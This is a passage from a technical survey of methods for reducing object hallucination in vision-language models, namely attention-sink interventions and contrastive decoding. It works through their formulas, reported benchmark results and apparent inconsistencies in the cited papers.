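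*Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) argues for redistributing attention. It reports a strong association between severe sink patterns and hallucination. In one head dominated by sinks, the image token that mattered for the answer received a tenth as much attention as the sinks, although the head still held the relevant information.

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested whether freeing this attention helps in ten newer models. They defined an image sink as an image token outside the object in question that receives at least 100 times an equal share of the attention to the image. Seven of the models had strong sinks. In four of them, whose layers let a token attend to all earlier tokens, the sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key once the average image key was subtracted. In the other three, all from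 the Gemma-4 family, the match was looser but still distinguished sinks from other image tokens. When the researchers copied the text sink's key into eight random image tokens in the first four models, those tokens drew 91% to 97% of the attention to the image. In these models, an image token therefore becomes a sink because its key resembles the text sink's key.

They then removed the sinks by shifting this component of their keys to the median of all image keys. The accuracies below are for questions about small details in large photographs. The last column, KL divergence, measures how much the probabilities for the first token of the answer changed, with 0 meaning no change:

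| Model | Sinks' share of attention to the image | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 73% | 73% | 0.004 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 71% | 68% | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 50% | 50% | 0.002 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 68% | 65% | 0.531 |

In the first three models, the freed attention went back to the text sink, and attention to the object in question stayed about the same. When Zhang and colleagues forced the freed attention onto the image instead, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve. This is a direct problem for methods that assume attending more to the right region would improve a model's answers.

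Gemma-4 is different because most of its layers let a token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. The question's tokens are too far from the text sink to attend to it, so image tokens act as sinks instead. Their values are of ordinary size, so the model uses their content, and removing them changed its output far more. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) suggests reducing hallucination by moving attention from sinks to informative image tokens, but also by preserving sinks that hold useful context. Which approach suits a model seems to depend on its architecture.

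### TAME: the eigenvalues behind anchor tokens

In *Intervening Anchor Token*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model concentrate its attention on a few anchor tokens. Their method, TAME, targets the query and key weights, which are the same for every token. They describe the result using token propagation probability, the chance that a token passes its information to the newest token.

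To calculate it, they replace softmax with a straight-line approximation. For token i in a sequence of T tokens, it gives

χᵢ = 1/T + (scoreᵢ − average score) / T

A token counts as active if its χᵢ lies between 0 and 1. For four tokens with scores of 1, 0, 0 and −5, the values of χᵢ are 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.75, so only the first three are active. The token propagation probability is the probability that χᵢ falls in this range when the inputs vary at random and the weights stay fixed. If only a few tokens have a high probability, attention is localized, and these tokens are the anchors.

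The calculation needs an assumption about the inputs. Tang and colleagues assume that the token vectors are independent draws from one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They also assume that the combined query-key matrix is symmetric and unrelated to the input. If W is this matrix multiplied by the covariance of the token vectors, and d is the dimension, χᵢ is approximately normal with

mean = (i/T − 1/2) × tr(W) / √d

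variance = (2i²/T² + 7/12) × tr(W²) / d

The trace, tr(W), is the sum of the eigenvalues of W, the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along certain directions. The trace of W² is the sum of their squares, which measures their spread. For example, the eigenvalues 1 and 1 have the same sum as 3 and −1, but the sum of squares is 2 for the first pair and 10 for the second.

The following probabilities come from putting three pairs of values into these formulas, for a token 10% of the way through the sequence and one 90% of the way through:

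| tr(W) / √d | tr(W²) / d | Early token | Late token | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0% | over 99% | Localized |
| 0 | 0.01 | 50% | 50% | Uniform |
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 3% | Vanishing |

Attention is localized when the eigenvalues cluster tightly around a nonzero value, and uniform when they average zero. Almost no token propagates when the eigenvalues are very widely spread.

Some localization is useful. If every token received the same attention, the outputs for different tokens would become more alike with each layer, and the model could no longer distinguish its inputs. Tang and colleagues argue that hallucination starts when anchors propagate too much and the image too little. In LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, captions with hallucinations had higher propagation probabilities than captions without. The formulas show when attention concentrates but not when concentration begins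 to cause errors, so that part of the argument depends on the correlation between propagation probability and hallucination.

The Gaussian assumption is also a problem because token vectors in a sentence are not independent, since each layer mixes information between them. Even if they were independent draws from one distribution, every earlier token would have the same expected score, so the mean could not depend on position as it does in the formula. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) gives a derivation of the same quantity, but one step adds variance in proportion to the distance between two tokens. This fits a random walk, where each token equals the previous one plus noise, rather than independent tokens. The theory is therefore more useful as a guide to what might matter than as a proof about real captions.

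TAME adjusts the variance of the eigenvalues during decoding to reduce the excess propagation. It requires no retraining and, according to Tang and colleagues, no extra inference time. Changing this matrix affects the attention weights. For example, multiplying it by 0.9 lowers the trace by 10% and the sum of squares by 19%. It also multiplies every raw score by 0.9, which makes the weights after softmax more even.

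Tang and colleagues conclude that penalizing summary tokens, as OPERA does, is unnecessary. Later scores reported by Zhang and colleagues for LLaVA-1.5-7B partly support this. TAME had a lower CHAIR-S than OPERA (41.3 versus 47.0), but its recall was also lower (74.4% versus 78.5%), so its captions mentioned fewer of the objects that were there. TAME still weakens the influence of anchor tokens, so it shows that this can be done without a penalty on logits but doesn't refute OPERA's explanation of hallucination.

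*KVSmooth* (2026) also acts before the model computes attention weights. It smooths each key and value with a running average over previous tokens, and smooths more strongly when the spread of a token's attention suggests that the token is becoming a sink.

### FarSight: spare positions that absorb attention

Tang and colleagues start from the requirement that attention weights add up to one. Their method, FarSight, lets some of the weight disappear. In an ordinary model, a token cannot attend to later tokens because a mask gives those positions a score of minus infinity, and softmax turns this into a weight of zero. FarSight gives them finite scores instead:

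score for a position k steps ahead = −k × σ

Tang and colleagues call the masked positions attention registers. After softmax, their method sets the weights on these positions to zero, so no information leaks back from later tokens. The remaining weights therefore add up to less than one. Tang and colleagues set σ to log₁₀₂₄(256) = 0.8.

Consider a token that can attend to a full stop, an image token and a word, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. Two masked positions follow it, with scores of −0.8 and −1.6. The printed pseudocode for FarSight also multiplies the ordinary scores by σ, a step that the paper's formula leaves out. The table shows the weights with and without that step:

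| Version | Full stop | Image token | Word | Lost to registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Registers only (formula) | 62.8% | 23.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Registers and scaling (pseudocode) | 56.1% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 7.4% |

The registers reduce all three weights by the same proportion, so they do not by themselves redirect attention from sinks to the image. The full stop still gets 2.7 times as much weight as the image token. Only the scaling redirects attention, by making the scores more similar. The registers mainly weaken heads that have no relevant token to attend to. For example, if all three ordinary scores were −2, the registers would absorb 62% of the weight.

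The registers have little direct effect on the next word. The newest token has no positions after it, so its weights still add up to one, as Tang and colleagues state. The registers can influence the next word only through the vectors of earlier tokens. Their scores fall so fast with distance that all the registers together receive less weight than one ordinary token with a score of zero. If an earlier token attended to 300 ordinary tokens with that score, the registers would absorb about 0.3% of its attention weight.

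FarSight is also meant to counter positional decay, the tendency of attention scores to shrink as the caption gets further from the image. Later tokens have fewer registers after them and keep more of their total weight, which gives the model a signal about absolute position. On LLaVA-1.5, FarSight lowered CHAIR-S from 48.0 to 41.6 and CHAIR-I from 13.9 to 13.2. It also lowered CHAIR-S from 55.6 to 51.8 on InstructBLIP and from 50.2 to 44.8 on Video-LLaVA.

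A comparison in the same paper suggests that positional decay explains only part of this gain. Tang and colleagues tested EDVT, an encoding that applies the rotation only to text tokens, which removes the effect of distance on attention to the image. On LLaVA-1.5, EDVT lowered CHAIR-S by 1.2 points and slightly raised CHAIR-I, while FarSight lowered CHAIR-S by 6.4 points. On Video-LLaVA, the reductions were closer, at 3.4 points for EDVT and 5.4 for FarSight. Distance may matter more for video, which has more image tokens. But EDVT may also cause errors because the model wasn't trained with it, and these would hide some of the benefit.

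### TokenPenalty: a formula and code that disagree

Zhang and colleagues scale the attention scores by a constant and add a penalty on distance. They call the method TokenPenalty in the title but mostly TokenTruth in the text. They aim to solve two problems, attention sinks and positional decay, by making attention more even. They propose that hallucination becomes more likely as the entropy of the attention weights falls. This is not fully consistent with the finding in *Beyond the Global Scores* that attention is more spread out for hallucinated words.

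According to the formula, the new score of token i for token j in attention head h is

new score(i, j) = σ × score(i, j) − mₕ × |i − j|

The scaling factor σ is 0.9. The slope mₕ sets how fast the penalty grows with distance in each head. With 32 heads, it falls from 0.84 in the first head to 0.004 in the last. Zhang and colleagues take this scheme from ALiBi, a way of encoding word order that makes models favor nearby tokens.

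This formula would make positional decay worse. In LLaVA-1.5 the image comes before the caption, so the penalty on the image grows with every new word. For an image token 300 positions back, even the last head subtracts 1.2 from the score, which cuts the token's weight relative to an unpenalized token by more than two thirds. The sixteenth head has a slope of 1/16 and subtracts 18.75, which divides the relative weight by more than 100 million. About half of the heads would give the image almost no weight.

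The code printed in the paper does something else. It computes the distance as j − i, which is negative for earlier tokens, and then applies a clamp that raises every negative number to zero:

| Position of token j | j − i | After the clamp | Penalty at slope 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 before | −300 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 before | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 after | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 after | 4 | 4 | 1 |

TokenPenalty's printed code applies the distance penalty only to later positions, so earlier tokens, including the image tokens, receive none. The later positions have a score of zero before the penalty, and the code sets their weights to zero after softmax. They therefore act as attention registers, as in FarSight. The printed code for the two methods is nearly the same, except that TokenPenalty uses a different slope in each head.

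That difference could matter. If a token can attend to 300 tokens, all with scores of zero, and has 300 masked positions after it, the registers in the last head would absorb 37% of the attention weight. In the first head they would absorb about 0.3%, as in FarSight.

The reported results fit the code better than the formula, since a model would probably write poor captions if half of its heads barely attended to the image. The newest token again has no registers in the code, which directly changes its attention only by multiplying all scores by 0.9. For the scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the FarSight example, this lowers the weight on the full stop from 66.5% to 63.6% and raises the weight on the image token from 24.5% to 25.9%.

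In both the formula and the code, Zhang and colleagues' penalty depends only on position and fixed slopes, although they describe it as dynamic and say that it acts on tokens with too much attention. Because it does not measure how much attention a token receives or whether the image supports the next word, a sink and an informative token at the same distance get the same penalty.

The main results are as follows:

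| Model | CHAIR-S before | CHAIR-S after | CHAIR-I before | CHAIR-I after | POPE F1 before | POPE F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.0 | 39.4 | 13.9 | 11.2 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 25.4 | 23.6 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 87.0 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.2 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 87.4 | 87.8 |

CHAIR-S fell by 18% on LLaVA-1.5, 7% on Qwen2-VL and 15% on Qwen2.5-VL. On the usual test of 500 images, the drop on Qwen2-VL would mean nine fewer captions that mention an object not in the image. POPE scores changed little for all three models.

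The size of the gain on LLaVA-1.5 is uncertain because the paper's other comparison gives different scores for the same model and method. In that comparison, CHAIR-S falls from 51.0 to 38.0 and CHAIR-I from 15.2 to 11.7, so CHAIR-S improves by 13.0 points, compared with 8.6 in the first. The two comparisons differ even more on POPE, where F1 rises by either 1.2 or 7.3 points. The first comparison's CHAIR scores for the unmodified model, OPERA and visual contrastive decoding are identical to those in Tang and colleagues' FarSight results, so they may have come from that paper rather than a new run.

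Recall with TokenPenalty is also inconsistent. It is 82.1% in the text but 75.2% in the table, the same as for the unmodified model. If the table is right, the method removed false objects without losing real ones, and the captions became only 4% shorter. That is still a good result, but it contradicts the text's claim that TokenPenalty has the highest recall in the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues state that they used σ = 0.9 in all experiments. But in their test of different values, the scores of both Qwen models on five general benchmarks match the main results only at σ = 0.8. They seem to have chosen the best value for each model on the same benchmarks they report, which tends to make the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

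### Token-Asymmetric Filtering: changing how image tokens see each other

The image tokens also attend to one another and to any text before them, which shapes what they represent before the caption begins. *Taming the Phantom* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces Token-Asymmetric Filtering (TAF), a method that intervenes at this stage. TAF looks for two kinds of token in the middle layers, where image tokens influence each other most.

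Phantom tokens are text tokens that receive unusually strong attention from the image tokens. TAF selects those whose score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and only in layers where the scores vary a lot. Anchor tokens in TAF are image tokens whose attention from other image tokens is at least one standard deviation above the average, whereas in OPERA they are punctuation marks. TAF multiplies the raw scores for anchor tokens by 1.2 and sets those for phantom tokens to zero.

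Ouyang and colleagues regard phantom tokens as misleading language that distorts how the model processes the image. But a token can attend only to what comes before it. In LLaVA-1.5 the image follows the system instructions and precedes the user's question, so only the system instructions can contain phantom tokens. These instructions are the same for every image, and they include the first token of the sequence, the best-known attention sink. TAF may therefore mostly reduce the weight on a text sink rather than remove a misleading word.

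TAF selects image tokens as anchors because they receive a lot of attention. Image sinks do too, and TAF has no test to tell the two apart, so it may strengthen some of the tokens that VisSink weakens.

The formula also has side effects. Multiplying by 1.2 raises a positive score but turns −5 into −6, so an anchor token with a negative score loses weight. Setting a phantom token's score to zero does not fully remove it, because softmax still gives a score of zero some weight, and a token whose score was negative gains weight. Negative scores may be uncommon here, because strongly attended tokens usually have high scores. Setting the score to minus infinity instead would reliably remove phantom tokens.

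TAF improved captions on all three models that Ouyang and colleagues tested with CHAIR:

| Model | CHAIR-S, greedy | CHAIR-S, TAF | CHAIR-I, greedy | CHAIR-I, TAF | Recall, greedy | Recall, TAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 15.1 | 13.0 | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 39.5 | 35.0 | 15.6 | 11.5 | 55.8% | 56.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 53.7 | 52.7 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 72.3% | 73.5% |

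Recall rose slightly in every case, so the lower hallucination scores do not come from naming fewer objects. CHAIR-S improved by only one point on mPLUG-Owl2.

With TAF, F1 on the adversarial split of POPE rose from 76.8 to 86.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 78.7 to 88.5 for Qwen2.5-VL. These gains are much larger than those of the other attention methods, partly because the starting scores are low. Zhang and colleagues measured an F1 of 87.4 for an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although they may have used a different version of the test. The TAF results also omit the share of "yes" answers, so a shift toward "yes" or "no" could account for some of the improvement.

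## Subtracting the predictions of a weakened second pass

The attention methods change the computation inside a single pass through the model. Contrastive decoding instead runs the model twice for every token, once on the normal input and once on an input that should make hallucination more likely, and subtracts the logits of the second pass from those of the first. This should lower the scores of words that the model would predict even without clear image information, relative to words that depend on the image.

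The idea comes from text-only models, where a weak "amateur" model runs alongside the main one, and words that only the amateur rates as likely lose probability. Multimodal versions run the same model twice and differ in how they weaken one of the passes.

### The contrastive formula

The usual formula is

new logit = (1 + α) × normal logit − α × weakened logit

This is the same as adding α × (normal logit − weakened logit) to the normal logit. The strength α is usually 1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary decoding.

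Take the caption "A dog sleeps on the couch. A" again, with a photograph that shows a book but no cup. Suppose that noise in the image hardly affects "cup", because the model expects cups in living rooms anyway, but makes "book" much less likely:

| Candidate | Normal logit | Weakened logit | Difference | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| book | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

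The probability of "cup" falls from 62% to 38%, and greedy decoding now writes "book".

The correction works only because the weakened pass lowered the logit of "book" more than that of "cup". If it had lowered "cup" by 0.6 and "book" by 0.2, the new logits would be 2.6 for "cup" and 1.7 for "book", and the probability of "cup" would rise to 71%. Contrastive decoding therefore needs a weakened pass that lowers the logits of true objects more than those of false ones.

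That is plausible for an object that comes purely from the language prior, but less so for one that comes from a misread part of the image. When LLaVA-1.5 mistook papayas for apples, the word "apple" depended on a few image tokens. A weakened pass that blurred the papayas would give "apple" a lower logit, and the subtraction would make the false word more likely.

### Four ways to weaken the pass

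*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* presents visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which adds random noise to the image in hundreds of small steps. In one example, the image shows a black banana. As the noise increases, "black" becomes less probable than "yellow" and "green", the usual colors of bananas.

Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) changes the prompt and keeps the image. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put a misleading role such as "You are a confused object detector" before the user's instruction. InstructBLIP feeds this text into the module that extracts image features for the instruction, so the role can change what the language model receives from the image. Both misleading roles and roles meant to make the model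 more confident increased hallucinations.

ICD computes each new logit as normal logit − λ × weakened logit. With λ at 0.5, it ranks the candidates the same way as the usual formula with α at 1, because each new logit is half the one that formula gives.

Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, argue that noise and strange instructions disturb everything at once, which can cause random errors instead of the hallucinations the model is prone to. Their method, SID, leaves the input unchanged. After an early layer of the weakened pass, it keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention from the newest token. If the question is about a cup in the foreground, the remaining tokens mostly show the background. SID repeats the selection for every new token, and the shorter sequence reduces the computation in the weakened pass. Discarding all image tokens after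 the first layer worked less well, which Huo and colleagues attribute to hallucinations unrelated to the scene.

M3ID, from Favero and colleagues, removes the image altogether. Its formula builds on their finding that the image's influence fades as the caption grows. They treat the normal log-probability l_c as a mixture of an ideal prediction l*, which never forgets the image, and the prediction without the image, l_u:

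l_c = γₜ × l* + (1 − γₜ) × l_u, with γₜ = exp(−λt)

The share of the ideal prediction, γₜ, shrinks as the number of tokens t increases. Solving for l* gives

l* = l_c + (1 − γₜ)/γₜ × (l_c − l_u)

M3ID uses the contrastive formula with a strength that grows during the caption. If λ is 0.02, the strength is 0.2 at the 10th token, 1.7 at the 50th and 6.4 at the 100th. VCD and SID keep the strength constant. *CRoPS* (2026), a paper on a later decoding method, describes this difference between M3ID and SID.

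With a λ this small, M3ID could hardly change a one-word answer, since the strength at the first token is only 0.02. Favero and colleagues also report a 21% gain in POPE accuracy for a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. That gain probably needed a larger λ or longer answers.

### The plausibility constraint

Subtraction can promote implausible words. Suppose "violin" has a logit of −4 in the normal pass and −12 in the weakened one. Adding the difference of 8 to the normal logit gives 4, which is higher than the 2.7 for "book". "Violin" was an unlikely choice in the normal pass, but the formula raises its logit because it was even less likely in the weakened pass. Subtraction can also penalize words that are correct in both passes, since a model can still use grammar and common sense to predict them when the image is noisy.

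VCD, ICD and SID therefore add a plausibility constraint. A candidate y stays in the running only if its probability in the normal pass is high enough compared with that of the top candidate:

p(y) ≥ β × p(top candidate)

With β at its usual value of 0.1, "violin" would need a probability of at least 6.2%, a tenth of the 62% for "cup". It has about 0.15%, so the constraint removes it.

The constraint also prevents contrastive decoding from changing very confident predictions. When the top candidate has more than about 91% of the probability, no other candidate can reach a tenth of that, so the subtraction cannot change the word. M3ID similarly skips the correction when the top probability exceeds a set threshold, to protect words that are obvious without the image. But both rules also protect confident hallucinations. With VCD, a false "cup" at 95% stays in the caption whatever the weakened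 pass predicts.

An experiment in the supplement to the VCD paper suggested early on that the constraint matters more than the subtraction. It used the existence, count, position and color questions from MME, a broad yes/no benchmark. LLaVA-1.5 scored 577 without the constraint, 592 with β at 0.1 and 635 with β at 0.5. Changing the subtraction's strength α between 0.25 and 1 only moved the score between 578 and 592. The experiment does not show how much the constraint would help without any subtraction.

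### Gains from answering "yes" more often

The main results for VCD compare sampling with and without the method. On the random COCO split of POPE, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7%. The supplement repeats the test with greedy decoding, and accuracy there rose much less, from 87.1% to 88.5%, while precision fell from 97.3% to 91.8% and recall rose from 76.3% to 84.6%. These greedy decoding figures imply that the model said "yes" to about 114 of 1,500 absent objects, up from about 31. Accuracy improved only because the model also recognized about 124 more of the objects that were present.

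Yin and colleagues traced this pattern to the weakened pass, which mostly missed objects, although they had expected it to hallucinate them. On the random COCO split, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 39.2% of the questions with the normal image, 28.2% with the noisy image and 23.6% with SID's weakened pass.

Subtracting a pass that leans toward "no" pushes the answer toward "yes". Suppose the logit of "yes" is 0.5 below that of "no" in the normal pass and 2.5 below it in the weakened pass. With α at 1, the logit of "yes" ends up 2 × (−0.5) + 2.5 = 1.5 above that of "no", so the answer becomes "yes".

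To show that such a shift is enough to raise the scores, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds a request to answer "yes" if possible to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy with greedy decoding, followed by its share of "yes" answers, both in percent:

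| Method | COCO, random | COCO, adversarial | GQA, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 / 39.2 | 83.6 / 42.6 | 80.9 / 54.0 |
| VCD | 88.6 / 46.4 | 81.9 / 53.1 | 78.0 / 63.3 |
| SID | 87.9 / 42.4 | 82.3 / 47.9 | 79.9 / 57.8 |
| Sham: added request | 87.6 / 40.2 | 83.7 / 44.0 | 80.5 / 55.9 |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6 / 44.2 | 83.6 / 50.1 | 76.4 / 65.9 |

The sham method that changes close answers to "yes" beats VCD on both COCO splits. On the adversarial GQA questions, where the model already output "yes" too often, all four methods lowered accuracy.

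The shift toward "yes" depends on the model. For InstructBLIP with sampling, the precision and recall in the VCD paper imply that VCD reduced the share of "yes" answers from about 48% to 45%, mainly by removing false positives.

### Sampling that becomes nearly greedy

Yin and colleagues' other explanation is the plausibility constraint. In their cell phone example, the wrong answer "Yes" had a probability of 8.8%. With β at 0.1, a candidate needs at least a tenth of the probability of "No", or 9.12%, so the constraint removes "Yes" and sampling always gives the right answer.

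They then tested the constraint by itself, without a second pass. These are LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracies on COCO, in percent. Every method except greedy decoding uses sampling:

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 |
| Constraint alone | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.8 |
| ICD | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.8 |
| SID | 86.6 | 83.6 | 80.9 |
| VCD | 87.8 | 85.8 | 81.1 |
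| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |

ICD scored exactly the same as the constraint alone, so its misleading instruction added nothing here. For VCD, the constraint explains 1.8 of the 4.2 points gained over sampling on the random split, so Yin and colleagues go too far in concluding that it accounts for nearly all the gains from contrastive decoding. The other 2.4 points are consistent with the shift toward "yes", which raises accuracy on this split. Greedy decoding, which needs only one pass, matched or beat VCD on the other two splits.

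The sham methods show that POPE scores can rise without better use of the image. VCD may still raise them in a different way, because two methods can reach the same accuracy by changing different answers. Finding out requires checking which answers the subtraction changes.

### Which answers the subtraction changes

Bendre and colleagues examined the effect of this subtraction on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 3,453 questions about present objects and 257 about absent ones. For each of these answers, they measured how much the subtraction changed the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. A positive change favors "yes".

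A method that targets hallucinations should push the 257 false answers toward "no" and leave the correct ones alone. The AUC below is the share of pairs in which the false answer moved further toward "no" than the correct one, where chance is 0.5:

| Method | AUC | Average shift, false "yes" | Average shift, correct "yes" | False "yes" answers pushed further toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
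| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's AUC cannot be distinguished from chance, and VCD made the model more certain of almost every hallucinated object. ICD shifted most false answers toward the correct one, but by too little to close the typical gap of 3.16 between "yes" and "no".

A weak test could also produce an AUC near 0.5, so Bendre and colleagues checked the test's sensitivity. An artificial shift designed to suppress "yes" for absent objects produced an AUC of 0.885. For VCD, the test could detect a targeted shift of 0.15, and VCD's actual shifts averaged 24 times that size.

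Bendre and colleagues also replaced the subtraction with a single constant, added to every question regardless of the image. The best constant, 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID. They chose this constant on the test questions, which slightly inflates its accuracy. They also tried VCD's average shift, 1.23, which they did not tune for accuracy, and it reached 86.48%. VCD would therefore have done better on these questions if it had applied its average shift to all of them, regardless of the image.

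VCD's effect seems more varied than the uniform shift toward "yes" that Bendre and colleagues describe. In their results, the shift averaged about 3.6 on questions that the model answered "yes". If the overall average of 1.23 covers all 9,000 questions, the average on the "no" answers was about −0.4. On average, then, VCD strengthened whichever answer was already more likely, with enough exceptions to raise the share of "yes" answers from 41.2% to 48.2%.

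SID's result also doesn't clearly support the paper's conclusion that the shift is unrelated to hallucination. An AUC of 0.691 is well above chance, and SID raised correct "yes" answers by 1.5 more than false ones, although it raised both. Subtracting a constant from SID's shift might turn it into a useful correction. Comparing that version with the best constant alone would show whether SID's weakened pass adds any information about the image.

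To explain the lack of selectivity, Bendre and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal vectors if the object was present. At layer 8 of the normal pass, it could, with an AUC of 0.958. They argue that the weakened pass also contains this information, so the subtraction cancels it. This fits ICD, whose weakened pass still scored 0.940. It fits VCD and SID less well, because their scores fell to 0.777 and 0.799, so some of the information differs between the passes. VCD's shift also peaked at layer 19, long after the object's presence was detectable, but they acknowledge that a late shift can still reflect that information. The layer analysis covers only LLaVA-1.5-7B on yes/no questions.

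### Captions and the greedy baseline

For captions, Bendre and colleagues used 500 COCO images and three models, two of them newer than LLaVA-1.5. These are the CHAIR-S scores, with β at 0.1 wherever the constraint applies:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
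| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding produces the fewest captions with false objects on every model. VCD includes the constraint but does worse than the constraint alone, so the subtraction cancels part of the benefit. On Qwen2.5-VL, the subtraction added false objects to about 26 more captions out of 500. The paper gives no CHAIR scores for ICD, so its conclusion about caption gains is based on VCD and SID.

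The constraint achieved over 90% of greedy decoding's improvement in CHAIR-S on the two newer models and about half on LLaVA-1.5, but it didn't produce the same text. On a scale from 0 to 1, Bendre and colleagues found a vocabulary overlap of only 0.41 between LLaVA-1.5's answers under the constraint and its greedy answers. The overlap with ordinary sampled answers was 0.31. Removing unlikely words seems to be enough to avoid many false objects, even when the captions differ in other ways.

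The main exception is SID on LLaVA-1.5, which scores 1.6 points better than the constraint alone. As a control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and kept the constraint. CHAIR-S was 51.5 with the random version of SID and 51.4 with the random version of VCD, both about two points better than the constraint alone. Since random numbers contain no information about the image, differences of this size are probably due to chance, including SID's lead of eight captions.

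The description of the control leaves unclear whether each step used a single random number for all candidates. If it did, that number would cancel in the softmax, and the control would be the same as the constraint alone. The two-point gap would then directly measure the chance variation between runs.

Yin and colleagues compared captions under greedy decoding, where the constraint has no effect because the top candidate always passes it. VCD and SID both made the captions worse, raising LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 21.6 to 25.4 and 24.9 respectively. The scores are much lower than in the other test, probably because the captions were shorter.

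Bendre and colleagues also looked at individual words in captions. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, the subtraction moved the scores of most real and most hallucinated objects among the top ten candidates in the same direction, so they conclude that it does not distinguish between the two. But the subtraction can still help if it raises real objects more than hallucinated ones, as SID did on all three models. On InternVL3, for example, real objects gained 1.08 on average and hallucinated ones 0.43. VCD and ICD showed almost no such gap. These averages mix different steps and images, however, and a larger rise for a real object helps only if it competes with a hallucinated one at the same step.

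### Evidence in favor of the subtraction

Huo and colleagues report that SID outperformed greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B, raising POPE accuracy from 88.8% to 89.3% on the random COCO split and from 79.3% to 83.3% on the adversarial one. With sampling and without the constraint, SID scored 87.2% on the random split, compared with 84.9% for ordinary sampling, 83.3% for VCD and 82.7% for ICD.

The four-point gain on the adversarial split conflicts with Yin and colleagues' result, where SID lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 82.3%. The two tests' results differ as much for the unmodified model as for SID. The low starting point of 79.3% seems to be the outlier, because Yin and colleagues' greedy scores average 85.5% over the three splits, which matches Bendre and colleagues' figure. On the pooled questions, Bendre and colleagues found a gain of only 0.4 points for SID.

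In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the subtraction more directly with 2,000 multiple-choice questions they wrote about COCO images, each offering one object that is in the picture and four that are not. For each option, they subtracted the weakened logit from the normal one, before applying any constraint, and averaged the difference over five arrangements of the options. The subtraction helps if this difference is, on average, larger for the real object than for the absent ones.

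They also tested AvisC, which weakens the pass in nearly the opposite way from SID. AvisC keeps the image tokens that receive unusually high attention and sets the rest to zero. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with sampling:

| Method | Questions where the subtraction favors the real object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
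| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The findings support the critics' view of VCD, which favored the absent objects more often than not, but contradict their view of the other methods. The results also vary by model. ICD favored the real object in only 42.4% of questions on InstructBLIP-7B, although Wang and colleagues designed it with that kind of model in mind.

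The method can score well on this test even if the weakened pass adds no new information. If the weakened pass rates all five options equally, the subtraction doubles the gaps between the normal logits. When the real object leads four equal rivals by one logit, this raises its probability under sampling from 40% to 65%. Accuracy improves, but greedy decoding would have chosen the real object without the subtraction. Chen and colleagues report no greedy baseline, so their accuracies cannot distinguish real correction from this sharpening.

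The same doubt applies to their POPE results for AvisC. With sampling, LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to 74.4% of the present objects and 8.1% of the absent ones. With AvisC, the rates were 76.0% and 7.0%. Both improved, which a simple shift toward "yes" cannot explain. But in Bendre and colleagues' test on the same three COCO splits, plain greedy decoding said "yes" to 76.7% of the present objects and 5.7% of the absent ones, and both rates are better than AvisC's.

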